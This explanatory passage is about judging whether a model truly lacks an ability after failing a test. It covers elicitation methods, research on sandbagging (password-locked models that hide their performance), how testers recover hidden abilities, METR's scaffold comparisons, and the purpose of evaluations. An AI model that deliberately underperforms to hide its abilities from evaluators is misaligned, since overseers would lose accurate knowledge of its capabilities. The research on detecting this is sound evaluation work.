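It might seem that a tester could get the same result by repeating the poor test. Five failures, counted as independent, would also bring the chance down to 2%. But they aren't independent if the missing detail causes the same mistake every time. Suppose that 42 of every 100 capable models always fail the poor test for this reason, and that the other 58 fail it 5% of the time through bad luck. That gives the same 45% failure rate on the first attempt. However often the tester repeats the test, those 42 models keep failing, so the chance of capability can't fall below

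$$\frac{0.42}{0.42 + 0.98} = 30\%.$$

A thousand repetitions would lower it by about one percentage point. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) states the general rule that evidence equally likely under two hypotheses leaves their odds unchanged. A comment on the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes an extreme case. If GPT-3 is set to always choose its most likely next word, and a prompt leads it to a wrong answer, it will give that answer every time, even when other settings would nearly always produce the right one.

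The result also depends on the starting odds. If the model has solved many similar tasks, the tester might start at 90% instead of 50%, and the same two failures would leave a 17% chance that it is capable. If the tester starts at 50% but capable models fail the good test 20% of the time instead of 5%, the chance would be 9%. The tester therefore needs some evidence that a thorough test rarely misses an ability.

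### Elicitation and its checks

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes its methods. Testers can write prompts that encourage planning, give the model tools such as a command line, generate several answers and choose the best, have copies of the model criticise one another, or train the model further. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have.

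Researchers need models whose abilities they already know to measure how often elicitation misses an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. These models can also stand in for models that underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging.

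Further training on good examples usually recovered hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of it, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples with many mistakes recovered less, no matter how many examples were used. This is a problem when testing abilities beyond those of the people who write the examples.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the check harder by having one team hide models' abilities and another look for them. Prompting did not reliably reveal them. Training on one correct example from the test in question restored the full performance of every model with a hidden ability, but training on examples from other tests did not. Training on the one correct example also raised the scores of some models that had nothing hidden, so a higher score after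 training doesn't prove that the model was hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model fails to show for other reasons.

Adjusting a model's internal activity can recover hidden performance as well as training does. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models. The method failed on models with a more disruptive kind of lock. For the eleven models, it also relied on recordings of their activity with the password present, which a real tester would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that a tester who knew the password wouldn't need elicitation, and builds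 its own comparison without the password.

These studies are good evidence that training can recover abilities that prompting misses. They don't provide a general miss rate to replace the 5%, because the researchers chose how to hide the abilities and most of the tasks had clear right answers.

Training can also teach a model something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with training. They propose measuring how much useful information the model takes from the training examples:

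$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ measures how unexpected the $i$th correct answer was to the model just before it trained on that answer, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average for new questions after training. If four answers score 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and new ones average half a bit after training, the model has absorbed $7 - 4 \times 0.5 = 5$ bits. Bringing out an existing ability should take less information than teaching a new one. The number of examples is not a reliable measure of that information, because one example can remove a lot of uncertainty. Some early improvement may also come only from learning the answer format. So far, the paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models, which don't give a cut-off for deciding whether a real model had an ability before training.

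If further elicitation stops raising a model's score, that is some evidence that the model has little undiscovered ability on the task. METR measures a model's "time horizon", roughly how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the elaborate coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither tool gave a significantly longer time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resamples of the results, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

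Scores on other tests may depend more on the scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark can do better than a general-purpose one. METR's result is therefore a reason to doubt that a better scaffold would have helped those two models on METR's tasks, but the check is still worthwhile on other tests.

### False beliefs about tools

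*A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies*, by Pfau, offers a different explanation for surprising failures. Nearly everyone who wrote the text that models learn from could see well, remember previous days and use tools reliably. A model trained on that text therefore tends to act as though it can do these things too. It may insist on a badly wrong answer about a picture. Pfau compares this to colour blindness, which people can have for years without noticing until a test reveals it. The remedy would be targeted training and testing in each area, so that the model learns what it can and can't do.

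In METR's transcripts, GPT-5 ended many runs by offering to do more work if the user wanted, although the test was automated and had no user. An agent that stops to wait for a reply in such a test could fail a task it was able to finish.

Pfau proposes this as the default explanation for any surprising failure, and calls such failures "very weak evidence" that the whole approach to building models has failed. That is plausible, since a fault that targeted training can fix is little evidence of what future models will do. But whether the present model can do the task is a separate question. If a model misreads a picture and insists that it is right, a false belief about its vision explains the insistence but not the misreading, which may come from poor vision.

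If researchers blame every failure by default on a model's false belief about its tools or memory, that explanation doesn't predict any particular failure. They can test it by telling the model exactly which tools and memory it has, or by briefly training it on what they can do, and then repeating the task. If the model now succeeds, the false belief probably caused the failure. If it still fails, the explanation has lost much of its support, and if researchers keep it anyway, no evidence could show that the model can't do the task.

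Some failures look more like bad judgement than a mistake about tools. In one of METR's runs, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of trying another approach.

### What the test is for

A model might find a flaw in a program when a security expert gives it a plan and the right tools, but give no useful answer to a shop owner who asks "Is my website safe?" Whether to say that the model "can find security flaws" depends on why someone wants to know.

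Testers looking for dangerous abilities have to consider what a determined and skilled person could get from the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guidance that a prompt unsuited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. To estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities, testers may need to revise their prompts repeatedly, and the network asks them to record each change and its effect. The AI Security Institute varies the amount of elicitation to match attackers with different levels of expertise, skill with models and computing power. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU code must use elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model.

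A claim about public benefit needs the opposite precaution. If a health service wants to know whether a chatbot will help patients, the test should give the chatbot only what patients would give it. A failure when tested this way supports the claim that patients can't rely on the chatbot, even if an expert could get the right answer from it. A high score on prompts written by doctors is not enough to show that patients will benefit, as the study of ten medical scenarios showed. Kapoor and colleagues note that one impressive success can show that a task is feasible but is little evidence of what would happen on a typical attempt.

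The purpose of an evaluation also determines how much doubt is acceptable. A 2% chance that a model can do a task it failed may not matter to a company choosing a booking assistant, but it could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether a model needs safeguards against helping someone build a weapon.

Even a well-supported claim of inability applies only to the model and conditions tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Among full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. The typical paper also tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

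Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search, does badly at diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI can't diagnose patients. They leave open whether the headline is true. A newer model with better tools might also fail, but someone would have to test it to find out.
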